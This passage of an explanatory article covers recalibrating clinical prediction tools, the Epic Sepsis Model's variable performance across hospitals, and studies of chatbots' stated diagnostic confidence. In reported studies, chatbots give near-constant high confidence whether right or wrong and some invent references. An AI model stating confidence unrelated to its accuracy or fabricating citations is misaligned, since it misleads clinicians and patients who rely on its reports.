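Pacholec and colleagues warn that their imaginary lymphoma tool, if trained at a referral centre, might do worse in rural practices, which have different cameras, staff and patients. The definition of the disease can also change. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three standard definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to the same 198,494 hospital visits. The share of visits with sepsis was 2.9%, 2.0% or 1.2%, depending on the definition. Probabilities calibrated to the broadest definition would, on average, be more than twice as high as they should be for the narrowest.

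If only the prevalence differs, a short calculation corrects the probabilities. For the other differences, a hospital needs confirmed diagnoses from its own patients.

### Correcting for a different prevalence

The correction uses odds:

corrected odds = displayed odds × (local odds of disease ÷ training odds of disease)

Suppose developers trained a tool on a group in which 50% of people had the disease, and it shows an 80% probability of disease for a patient at a hospital where 5% of patients have it. The displayed odds are 0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 4. The odds of disease are 1 in the training group and 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 1/19, at the hospital. Multiplying the displayed odds by the hospital odds and dividing by the training odds gives corrected odds of 4/19, or about 0.21. The corrected probability is 0.21 ÷ 1.21, or about 17%.

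A reading of 80% can be right for the training group but too high for a hospital where fewer people are ill. Suppose 40% of ill people and 10% of well people get this reading in both places. Among 1,000 people in the training group, 500 are ill, so 200 ill people and 50 well people get the reading, and 80% of those 250 are ill. Among 1,000 people at the hospital, 50 are ill, so 20 ill people and 95 well people get the reading, and about 17% of those 115 are ill.

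| Displayed, after training at 50% prevalence | Corrected for 20% prevalence | Corrected for 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 80% | 50% | 17% |
| 95% | 83% | 50% |
| 99% | 96% | 84% |

The decision threshold needs review at the same time. If the hospital corrects the displayed probabilities to 5% prevalence but leaves the threshold at 10%, the tool will flag only patients whose original probability was at least 68%.

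The calculation needs the prevalence in the data used to train or last calibrate the tool, which only the manufacturer can supply. It also needs a reasonably accurate estimate of local prevalence. In the worked case, the corrected probability would be 11% if the true local prevalence were 3%, and 26% if it were 8%.

The main assumption is that scores have the same distribution among ill people in both places, and likewise among well people. If the new hospital's ill patients have earlier, milder disease and only 20% of them get a reading of 80%, then 10 of the 105 patients with that reading are ill, so the correct probability is about 10%.

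The assumption also fails when prevalence differs for a reason that the tool already takes into account. *Shift Happens* (2021) distinguishes two relevant kinds of *dataset shift*, the general name for a difference between the old data and the new. In *prior probability shift*, the disease becomes more or less common but looks the same in those who have it, and the correction works. In *covariate shift*, the patients' characteristics change but the chance of disease for any given set of characteristics does not. For example, a hospital may have less heart disease only because its patients are younger. A tool that uses age already gives those patients lower probabilities, and the correction would lower them a second time. If the average displayed probability for recent local patients already matches the local prevalence, the correction will do more harm than good.

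In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) tested the correction on a tool that estimates whether an infection will resist a given antibiotic. They trained models on three American hospital systems and applied them to a fourth, in 20 combinations of model and hospital. The correction reduced calibration error in 15 of the 20, and the average across all 20 fell from 4.4 percentage points to 3.3. In the five combinations where resistance rates differed by at least three points, it helped in four, and the average error fell from 6.1 points to 3.7. The gain is modest and relied on the fourth hospital's actual resistance rate, which a buyer would have to estimate.

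They also resampled the data to create larger gaps. At a local resistance rate of 40%, the correction cut the median error from 20 points to 6. But the resampling kept the distributions of scores fixed, so the assumption held by design.

### Recalibrating on local patients

A hospital with enough confirmed diagnoses can fit a correction to its own results. The methods differ mainly in how many numbers they estimate.

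*Temperature scaling* divides every logit, the raw score inside the tool, by one number called the temperature. An analyst chooses the temperature that makes the probabilities best fit the patients' diagnoses. For a tool that looks for one disease, a logit of 3 gives a probability of e³ ÷ (1 + e³), or 95.3%. At a temperature of 2, the logit becomes 1.5 and the probability falls to 81.8%.

The diagnosis stays the same, as it did for the X-ray network with doubled logits, because every patient above 50% stays above 50%. A tool that picks the likelier answer therefore keeps its accuracy. (A tool with a threshold of 90% would stop flagging this patient unless somebody converted the threshold as well.)

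For the same reason, temperature scaling can't correct for prevalence. No temperature will turn the 80% in the worked case into 17%. Godau and colleagues therefore add a shift for each diagnosis and fit it on the developers' own calibration data, weighting the patients to match the diagnoses expected at the new hospital. This method needs an estimate of local prevalence but no new diagnoses. It kept the calibration error close to zero even when one diagnosis was ten times as common as another or when the prevalence estimates were slightly wrong. Few developers recalibrate at all. Godau and colleagues found that only one of 53 papers using the same image collections mentioned it.

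*Platt scaling* fits a logistic regression to the tool's raw score:

log-odds of disease = a + b × score

Platt scaling can turn a suspicion score into a probability using the equation log-odds = a + b × score, provided that the log-odds rise roughly in a straight line with the score. *Logistic recalibration* uses the same equation but replaces the score with the log-odds of the displayed probability. This is the regression that gives the calibration slope, and the hospital now displays the probabilities it produces. With a = −0.5 and b = 0.6, a displayed 90% becomes 69% and a displayed 10% becomes 14%.

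Fixing b at 1 leaves only a to estimate, which shifts every patient's log-odds by the same amount. The prevalence correction also does this, subtracting 2.94 in the worked case, but here the hospital's own diagnoses determine the size of the shift.

*Isotonic regression* fits probabilities that rise in steps and never fall as the score increases, without assuming a straight line. It sorts patients by score, compares the observed share of disease in neighbouring groups, and merges two groups whenever the one with the higher score has the lower share. DermaSensor's scores of 7 and 8 would get the same probability, because a slightly smaller share of the lesions that scored 8 were malignant.

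| Method | What it fits | Local data | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence correction | Nothing; the shift comes from two prevalences | An estimate of local prevalence | Wrong if ill or well patients score differently in the two places |
| Temperature scaling | One number, which moves probabilities towards or away from 50% | About 100 patients with the disease and 100 without | Can't correct probabilities that are all too high or all too low |
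| Intercept only | One shift for everyone | About 100 of each | Leaves extreme probabilities too extreme |
| Platt scaling or logistic recalibration | A shift and a slope | About 200 of each | Can't fix an error confined to one range of scores |
| Isotonic regression | A staircase with as many steps as the data support | 1,000 patients or more, and several hundred with the disease | Copies chance variation, and can show 0% or 100% at the ends |

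The sample sizes are rough guides, not established minimums. Even the simplest fit is imprecise in a small sample. With the 1,000 patients in the running example, 100 of them ill, chance error in the fitted shift could change a correct 80% to anything from 75% to 84%. A hospital with fewer than 100 ill patients is probably better off with the prevalence correction.

A correction should be tested on different patients from those used to develop it. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues used isotonic regression to cut the median calibration error of 24 of their models from 32 points to 1.4. But they chose between isotonic regression, another method and no correction based on which did best on the test patients, then reported results for those same patients. They acknowledge that these figures are optimistic.

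None of these methods makes a tool better at telling ill patients from well ones. Correcting ADNEX, for example, left its AUC unchanged. When Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues applied a model trained only at Stanford to a hospital system in North Carolina, its AUC for predicting resistance to the antibiotic vancomycin fell from 0.84 to 0.74. Recovering that loss requires retraining the model.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

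The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-studied example of a tool whose results vary from hospital to hospital. Epic Systems, which makes the electronic records software that more than half of American hospitals use, released it in 2018. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score crosses a threshold the hospital chooses.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 2,552 of them with sepsis. At a threshold of 6, the model alerted staff during 6,971 stays and caught 843 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%. Its probabilities were poorly calibrated, and its AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

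University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap between claimed and measured performance to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, so the model partly predicted what clinicians had already noticed. The article describes the AUC as sorting patients correctly 63% of the time, which is easy to mistake for accuracy, but accuracy at the threshold studied was about 80%.

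Later studies found that the Epic sepsis model's results depended on the hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three studies of the model and got an AUC of 0.65. Real differences between the studies, rather than chance, accounted for 99.7% of the variation in their results, so the pooled figure is a poor guide to how the model performs at any one hospital.

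Epic released a second version in 2022, which a hospital can retrain on its own records. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organizations still had the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had adapted it to local data. To compare them, they set the threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of cases:

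| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold score | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version performed better than the first at every site. On the same visits, the first had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14%. But a score of 20 was well above the threshold at Michigan and well below it at Emory. MetroHealth had the best AUC, yet alerts were right more often in Oregon, where sepsis was over three times as common.

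Wong and colleagues' 60% sensitivity also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, which the model needs to give a reliable score that early. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught about 42% of the total.

Dutta and colleagues report the clearest calibration figures. They trained the second version on about 250,000 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in and around Boston, then ran it for nearly six months without showing anyone the scores. However high they set the threshold, no more than half of the patients above it had sepsis, so a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. Read as percentages, the scores had an expected calibration error of 5 points for Sepsis-3, the definition used in training, which is large when only 2.9% of visits involved sepsis. The model produces a suspicion score, and the hospitals'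 5,832 sepsis cases were plenty of data to convert it into a probability.

The model had both its highest AUC, 0.94, and its worst calibration error, 7 points, with the definition that American hospitals use in quality reporting.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied the version without local training in 31,951 stays at three Massachusetts hospitals, using the threshold of 25 that Epic suggests for a first evaluation. When they used each patient's highest score, as most studies do, the AUC was 0.86 and the PPV 14.5%. When they judged each hourly score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and the PPV about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly results are closer to the situation of a nurse looking at an alert.

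Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts to reduce the load on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance, because an early false alarm often suppressed the alerts closer to the onset of sepsis.

### What to log and how often to check

A calibration study goes out of date because patients, treatments and measuring methods change. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every prediction model therefore has an implicit expiry date. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues' models had an AUC about 0.04 lower when tested on later patients than when tested on patients from the same period.

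To notice such changes, a hospital needs a record of every prediction, including those that raised no alert:

- the number displayed, the time and the ward
- the software version and the threshold in force
- whether staff saw the result, and what tests and treatment followed
- the eventual diagnosis, and the definition behind it.

*Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (Kelly, 2026) proposes rechecking calibration and performance every year and whenever the software or the mix of patients changes. The developer would supply the evidence, and the hospital's own safety officer would verify it against the results at installation. Each hospital would decide how large a change is unacceptable, since few accepted limits exist.

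A yearly check is slow for a tool in daily use. Dutta and colleagues checked the AUC every week and found no drift, but they had about 240 sepsis cases a week. At a small hospital with five cases a month, a weekly AUC would mostly reflect chance. The hospital can still track the average displayed probability and the share of patients flagged, since neither requires diagnoses. A sudden jump in either is worth investigating.

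Some diagnoses also take months to confirm. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests tracking an earlier outcome as a warning, such as five-day survival for a tool that predicts 30-day survival.

A software update can change what a score means. Studies of the first Epic model used thresholds of 5, 6 or 8. At Mass General Brigham, 21% of visits reached a score of 9 on the second version, so a hospital that installed the update and kept its old threshold could have had alerts for more than a fifth of its patients. A local recalibration fitted to the old version's scores is also invalid for the new one. The safest course is to run the new version silently alongside the old one and refit the correction before switching. In the United States, a manufacturer can agree on a plan for future changes with the FDA in advance, including the tests an update must pass, and a hospital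 can ask for the results.

### When treatment changes the results

When an alert leads to treatment that prevents sepsis, the records can make the alert look like a false alarm. Suppose a tool flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of the 100 would develop sepsis without early treatment. Staff treat all 100 and prevent 20 of the cases. Of the 900 unflagged patients, 10 develop sepsis. The records now show a PPV of 20% instead of 40% and a sensitivity of 67% instead of 80%. Both figures would fall further if treatment prevented more cases.

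Recalibrating the tool on these records would halve the probability displayed for the flagged patients. Staff might then treat fewer of them, and sepsis cases would rise again.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, give a correction:

true PPV = observed PPV + (cases prevented ÷ patients flagged)

In this example, the corrected PPV is 20% + 20 ÷ 100 = 40%. The NPV needs no correction, provided the tool affects treatment only through its flags. Nobody can count the prevented cases directly, so Ansari and colleagues estimate them from how much more often staff have given the treatment since the tool was introduced and how well the treatment works. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the quality of the evidence about the treatment, and the method has worked in simulations but not yet in a hospital. It also applies only to tools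 that make one prediction per patient, so it can't be used for the Epic model.

Alerts can also make a tool look better than it is. Under Sepsis-3, patients count as having sepsis only if staff order cultures and antibiotics. An alert prompts staff to order both, so more flagged patients meet the definition. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their study, though sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived.

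A silent trial, like the ones at Mass General Brigham and in Tuttle and colleagues' study, avoids both problems because no one acts on the scores. It is worth doing before installation, because afterwards a hospital would have to hide the tool's output for some patients to get a clean comparison, and that is hard to justify once staff rely on it. Tools that find disease already present, such as a tumour on a scan, are less prone to these problems because treatment doesn't change the biopsy result.

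### Signs that a tool needs recalibrating, restricting or withdrawing

| Action | Signs |
|---|---|
| Recalibrate | The AUC is steady, but the displayed probabilities are consistently too high or too low. Local prevalence has changed, or the manufacturer has updated the software. Treatment prompted by the tool doesn't explain the gap. |
| Restrict | The tool works in one setting and not in another. The second Epic model's AUC at Mass General Brigham, for sepsis within eight hours, was 0.90 in the emergency department and 0.76 in intensive care. Or it fails for one group of patients or one type of scanner. |
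| Suspend | The scores or the number of flags change suddenly and nobody knows why, or the hospital can't find out which version it is running. |
| Withdraw | A flag barely changes the chance of disease: in the 2021 Michigan study, an alert raised it from 7% to 12%. After recalibration, nearly every patient gets a probability close to the prevalence. Retraining hasn't helped, or the manufacturer won't do it. |

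## Judging the confidence a chatbot states

Clinicians and students also put diagnostic questions to general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and can ask for a confidence percentage with each answer. These chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks that write text piece by piece. A chatbot's percentage is harder to check than a sepsis score because it can come from any of three calculations and can change when the user repeats the question.

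### Where the percentage comes from

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each position it calculates a logit for every token in its vocabulary, converts the logits to probabilities with softmax, and picks a token partly at random. This process can yield three kinds of confidence figure:

- *Stated confidence* is a number the model writes when the user asks how sure it is. It produces "95%" in the same way as every other word in the answer.
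- *Token probability* is the probability that the model gave to the words of its answer while choosing them.
- *Agreement* is the share of repeated attempts at the same question that end in the same answer.

Token probability measures how likely a model is to use particular wording, though it sounds like the most objective of these. Suppose that a model reading a heart tracing gives "heart attack" a probability of 0.40, "myocardial infarction" 0.35 and "pericarditis" 0.25. The 0.35 is the product of 0.36 for "myocardial" and 0.97 for "infarction" after "myocardial". A heart attack and a myocardial infarction are the same thing, so that diagnosis has a total probability of 75%, although the likeliest phrase has a probability of only 40%.

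Researchers can partly get around this by scoring every answer on a fixed list and rescaling the scores to add up to 100%. Tang and Chen (2026) did this in *OmniMed-Jev* with a medical model they had trained to answer in text. Its confidence was still off by an average of 26 percentage points when it sorted 200 medical images into classes. One likely reason is the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) note in *Just how sure are you?* that token probabilities become less reliable after developers train a model on human ratings of its answers.

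### What a chat window shows

Someone using an ordinary chat window can ask the chatbot for a confidence figure and can repeat the question in new chats to see how often the answers agree. They usually can't see the token probabilities. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) explains that methods needing a model's internals don't work on closed commercial products such as ChatGPT, which is why much recent research focuses on stated confidence.

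Other settings are hidden too. Abou-Bakr, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested two chatbots through their websites and could not fix the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. They also could not identify the exact software build or tell whether the website had shrunk their photographs.

An ordinary chatbot has no record of its answers to similar cases and the confirmed diagnoses, so a "95%" it writes does not summarize its past success. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, a study of children's wrist X-rays, reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images. A number that varies so little can hardly help a reader judge any one prediction.

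A chatbot's stated probability can also be inconsistent with its answer. In *Predictive accuracy of a general-purpose artificial intelligence model for cut-out*, ChatGPT predicted whether the metalwork in a repaired hip would break out of the bone. It answered yes for 377 patients but gave only 104 of them a probability of 50% or more. A specialized tool with a 10% threshold is designed to answer yes at probabilities well below 50%, but nobody had given ChatGPT a threshold.

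The same paper reports that confidence was "inverted", because the median probability of breakage was 9% when ChatGPT was right and 40% when it was wrong. That doesn't follow, because the probability of breakage is not the same as confidence in the label. A correct "no" should come with a low probability.

### Thirty-six heart tracings

In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, Akar, Kokulu and Sert (2026) gave 36 electrocardiograms (ECGs) to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026. All the patients had received emergency imaging of the heart's arteries, which found a blockage in 24 of them. Each chatbot judged every ECG five times, in separate chats, answering yes or no and stating its confidence.

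| | ChatGPT 5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, by majority of five answers | 24 of 36 (67%) | 20 of 36 (56%) |
| Mean stated confidence when right | 75.1% | 93.9% |
| Mean stated confidence when wrong | 72.7% | 92.7% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.230 | 0.400 |
| Agreement between chats (kappa: 0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.49 | 0.24 |

Gemini's stated confidence was about 93% whether it was right or wrong. ChatGPT's was 2.4 points higher when it was right, which is statistically reliable but too small to help a doctor judge a single answer. A program that gave every patient a 67% chance of a blockage, the share who actually had one, would have a Brier score of 0.222, slightly better than ChatGPT's and far better than Gemini's. Queen of Hearts, a neural network built for this one task, got 31 of the 36 cases right.

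The counts also show that a chatbot's stated confidence can be far from the patient's risk. Gemini's majority answer was "no" for 16 patients, and 10 of them (63%) had a blocked artery. A doctor who took "No, 95%" to mean a 5% risk would have been badly wrong. Blockages were unusually common in this group, but Gemini's "no" would tell a doctor little in any group. Its negative likelihood ratio was 0.83, so a "no" would lower a starting chance of 10% only to about 8%. All these figures are imprecise because they come from only 36 ECGs.

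### When the number hardly varies

*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on photographs that people had taken of their own skin. Each model listed up to three diagnoses and rated its confidence in each from 1 to 5. Across 318 cases, the average rating for the first diagnosis was between 4.1 and 4.2 for all three models, with a standard deviation of at most 0.5.

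The models' confidence ratings had little relation to the difficulty of the case. The correlation between a model's confidence and the confidence of the three dermatologists who reviewed the same photographs was 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.08 for Gemini and 0.18 for Claude, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A clinic that sent a dermatologist only the cases where the model reported low confidence would therefore miss many of the cases that dermatologists find hard.

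When Gemini rated a diagnosis 5 out of 5, at least one dermatologist had listed the same diagnosis 67% of the time. For GPT-4o-mini, the figure was 47%. Dolphin and Knowles call this overconfidence, which assumes that a rating of 5 means 100% confidence. The dermatologists also disagreed among themselves, and no biopsy confirmed which diagnosis was right. Neither problem affects the finding that the models gave nearly the same rating every time. All three models were cheap, and the study didn't test the same companies' flagship models of the time.

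Even when a chatbot's stated confidence correlates with correctness, it may not reveal the chatbot's mistakes. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* (Dhaimade and Henderson, 2026) tested GPT-5.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.0 in ordinary chat windows on 331 multiple-choice questions about gum disease. When GPT-5.0 got the questions one at a time, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 13% with each extra point of stated confidence, or 3.3-fold with a ten-point rise.

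When Dhaimade and Henderson used confidence to predict which answers were wrong, they caught between 0% and 1.9% of them. The 1.9% was one of the 52 questions GPT-5.0 got wrong in one format. GPT-5.0 was right 84% of the time in that format, and its stated confidence almost never fell low enough that an answer was more likely to be wrong than right. For Claude, and for GPT-5.0 when it received the whole exam at once, the link between confidence and correctness was not statistically reliable once the analysis accounted for the order of the questions.

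### Better results, and why they don't carry over

Abou-Bakr and colleagues found that chatbots' stated confidence was more useful in a narrower task. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 the photographs and histories of 200 patients, each with one of four blistering diseases of the mouth, and named the four diseases in the prompt. The chatbots rated their confidence as low (under 50%), moderate (50–79%) or high (80% and over).

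| Stated confidence | Claude Opus 4.7: correct | Gemini Pro 3: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 of 18 (22%) | No answers |
| Moderate | 92 of 94 (98%) | 52 of 72 (72%) |
| High | 88 of 88 (100%) | 120 of 128 (94%) |

A specialist who rechecked only Claude's 18 low-confidence answers would have caught 14 of its 16 errors. But Claude's expected calibration error (ECE) was 25 points, against 8 for Gemini, because its percentages were much too low. Even its "moderate" answers were almost always right. Recalibration on local cases could correct that, but no adjustment would have helped with Gemini's confidence on the ECGs, which was always 93%. The task was also easier than ordinary practice, since every patient had one of the four listed diseases.

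Calibration on exam questions can look good too. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models 2,000 medical exam questions each, then showed each model its own answer and asked for a certainty score from 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), 6.0 points, but ranked third for accuracy, at 88.6%. Gemini 2.5 was more accurate, at 90.4%, but its ECE was 9.4 points. The average error varied between specialties, from 4 points for skin questions to 14 for social and preventive medicine.

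These results transferred poorly to a different test of some of the same models. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 94 multiple-choice quiz cases with images. Calibration error was higher than on the exam questions, rising from 6 points to 34 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 6 to 18 for GPT-5, and from 13 to 47 for GPT-4o. The small number of quiz cases inflates these errors somewhat, but not by enough to explain Claude's. Its accuracy dropped from 89% to 49%, and its stated confidence did not fall correspondingly.

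### Repeating the question

Han and colleagues ran every case 20 times to compare stated confidence with agreement among the 20 answers. They also tried a combined score, which multiplies the share of attempts that gave an answer by the average confidence stated for it. If 12 of 20 attempts choose A with an average confidence of 80%, A scores 48%. The AUCs below measure how well each figure separates correct answers from wrong ones.

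| Model | First answer correct | AUC, stated confidence | AUC, agreement | AUC, combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Gemini 3 Pro's stated confidence was practically no better than chance, and asking repeatedly made a large difference. For Claude, asking once for a number worked about as well as asking 20 times. The combined score had a lower calibration error than stated confidence in all four models, but the error was still 10 points for GPT-5 and 36 for GPT-4o. Han and colleagues developed and tested the score on the same 94 cases, so it may do worse on others.

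About ten repeats gave most of the benefit, but they took GPT-5 an average of 16 minutes per case. Repetition also can't expose an error that the model makes every time, and these models gave highly consistent answers even when they were wrong.

### Scoring accuracy and confidence together

Accuracy has changed quickly on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), a set of difficult cases from Ashoka University in India. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Gemini 3.0 Pro correctly diagnosed 51% of the 50 cases in the first version, compared with 30% for GPT-5 two months earlier. Trainees correctly diagnosed 45% and radiologists 83%.

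The second version has 200 cases and a measure called RadLE-C, which scores correctness and confidence together. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the scoring rules. A model rates its confidence from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know", which scores zero. A correct answer with high confidence earns full points, and a wrong one with high confidence loses the same number.

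The maximum score is 2,000, or 10 points a case. A model that answered every case with full confidence and was right on 120 would score 1,200 − 800 = 400. If it said "I don't know" on half of the cases it got wrong, it would score 800 with the same number of correct diagnoses.

Radiologists scored 988.7, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, ahead of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. These scores don't measure accuracy, so 758 out of 2,000 doesn't mean that Claude was right 38% of the time. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro led the models and came close to the radiologists. Many of the specialized medical models attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

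Of these tests, only RadLE-C includes models from mid-2026. Its results suggest that these models still trail radiologists more in deciding when to hold back than in making the diagnosis. Newer models have come out since, and their stated confidence needs separate testing.

### Training a model to state better confidence

Senoglu and colleagues tried to base a model's stated confidence on how often it had answered correctly. They started with two small open models, MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and 4,000 multiple-choice questions about medical images. They made four versions of each question by combining either the real image or a black one with either the original wrong options or different ones. Each model answered each version ten times. If it was right seven times, its target confidence for that version was 70%.

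The training penalty had four parts. One pushed the stated confidence towards the target. Another pulled it towards 50%, to stop the model from drifting to the extremes. A third required confidence to fall as much as accuracy did when the image was blacked out, so that it would depend on the image's contribution. The last kept the model's answers close to those it gave before training.

Averaged over three sets of test questions, the calibration error fell from 42 to 16 points for MedGemma and from 56 to 17 for Qwen. The AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones rose to 0.69 for both models, from 0.55 for MedGemma and 0.53 for Qwen. On the hardest set, where the models were right about a fifth of the time, the AUC stayed at chance, with 0.51 for MedGemma and 0.49 for Qwen. MedGemma's calibration error on that set still fell from 66 points to 18, because the model learned to state lower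 confidence on nearly everything. This change makes the model less misleading but doesn't help a clinician choose which answers to check.

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) presents a method intended to match the confidence a model states to its internal confidence. Such a model would state low confidence when its internal confidence was low, but if it had high internal confidence in a wrong diagnosis, it would state high confidence in that diagnosis.

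Tang and Chen's model scores each option on a list, as MedJev does, instead of writing a confidence number, and they trained those scores directly. The calibration error fell from 26 points to 8 on image classes and from 30 to 1 on chest X-ray findings, with about the same accuracy as before. The 1-point error is for the model's confidence in its label, pooled over every finding, present or absent. Averaged across findings, the model detected only 56% of those that were present, and about 60% of those it reported were there. All these results come from multiple-choice or list-based tests, so they don't show how a chatbot would do with an open question about a patient.

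### A procedure for clinicians and students

1. Ask for alternatives, and leave the list open. Ask what else could explain the findings, what would tell the possibilities apart, and whether the information is enough to decide. If you supply a list, include "none of these". When Tang and Chen removed the correct option, their model usually picked a plausible runner-up. Use the alternatives as things to check, because the numbers beside them may be no better. Senoglu and colleagues tried asking for two guesses with a confidence for each and averaging over five attempts, which reduced Qwen's calibration error but increased MedGemma's.

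2. Repeat the question in new chats with the same wording. In the same chat, the model's earlier answer is part of the text it works from. Try ten times if the decision matters and there is time. If the diagnosis changes, treat the question as unanswered. If it stays the same, the answer may still be wrong.

3. Don't accept references as proof. In the gum-disease exam, GPT-5.0 gave seriously wrong or invented references for 135 of 262 answers when it took the whole exam at once, and Claude Sonnet 4.0 for 18 of 322. For neither model did a valid reference reliably predict a correct answer.

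4. Test the chatbot on local cases with confirmed diagnoses, without patients' identities and preferably never published, since the model may have met published ones in training. Record the model's name, the date, the answer and the stated confidence, then count how many answers were right at each level. If nearly every answer comes with 90% or more, the number can't sort the good answers from the bad. As with any calibration check, a few dozen cases give only a rough guide. Repeat the test when the model changes.

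5. Don't use the stated figure as the patient's risk or as the model's accuracy. Estimate the patient's risk from the starting probability and from tests with known sensitivity and specificity. Take the model's accuracy from a count of its answers on cases like this one. In the notes, "ChatGPT suggested pericarditis in 7 of 10 chats and stated 90%" is an accurate record, while "pericarditis, 90%" turns the chatbot's wording into a finding about the patient.

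## Choosing what to show the clinician

Once a hospital has a reliable number, it has to decide how to display it. It could show a percentage, a category such as "high risk", a count of similar patients, an error rate, or nothing when the tool is unsure. Most experiments on these displays measure whether people follow the tool, and they offer much less evidence about what people think the number means.

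### Confidence and accuracy on one screen

In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) recruited 1,224 members of the public online to predict whether someone who had been on a speed date would want to see their date again. Each participant read a profile and made a guess. They then saw a model's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its accuracy on past cases, and gave a final answer.

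Participants were randomly assigned a stated accuracy of 60% or 90%, and confidence scores that ran either from 50% to 80% or from 80% to 100%. The table shows how much the higher figure changed people's responses over the first 20 predictions, in standard deviations. It includes only the half of participants whose model was actually right 55% of the time.

| What Rechkemmer and Yin measured | Effect of higher confidence | Effect of higher stated accuracy |
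|---|---|---|
| Belief that a prediction was correct | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| How often the final answer matched the model's | 0.12 (may be chance) | 0.17 |
| How often people who disagreed switched to the model's answer | 0.15 (may be chance) | 0.17 |
| Trust in the model, as people rated it afterwards | None found | 0.37 |

Confidence changed people's beliefs more than stated accuracy did, but stated accuracy affected their behaviour more reliably. The difference in behaviour was small at this stage and became clearer after participants learned how the model had done on those first 20 predictions. From then on, that record had more influence than confidence on how often people followed the model, though 20 predictions are too few to say much about any model.

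A doctor who has read that a tool is "96% sensitive" might likewise follow its prediction for a patient even when its confidence in that prediction is only 20%. But the participants were laypeople making low-stakes guesses, and they had good reason to discount confidence, because the more confident model gave every prediction an 80% to 100% chance of being correct and was right barely more than half the time.

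*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 184 participants tried 20 hard logic puzzles. They then saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on ten puzzles. The label was helpful on eight puzzles (high when the AI was right, low when it was wrong), misleading on seven (the reverse), and medium on five.

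Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles where the confidence label matched the suggestion's correctness and by 2 points where the label was reversed. People who started with a wrong answer mostly kept it when the correct suggestion came with low confidence. People who started with a right answer were more willing to abandon it when the wrong suggestion came with high confidence.

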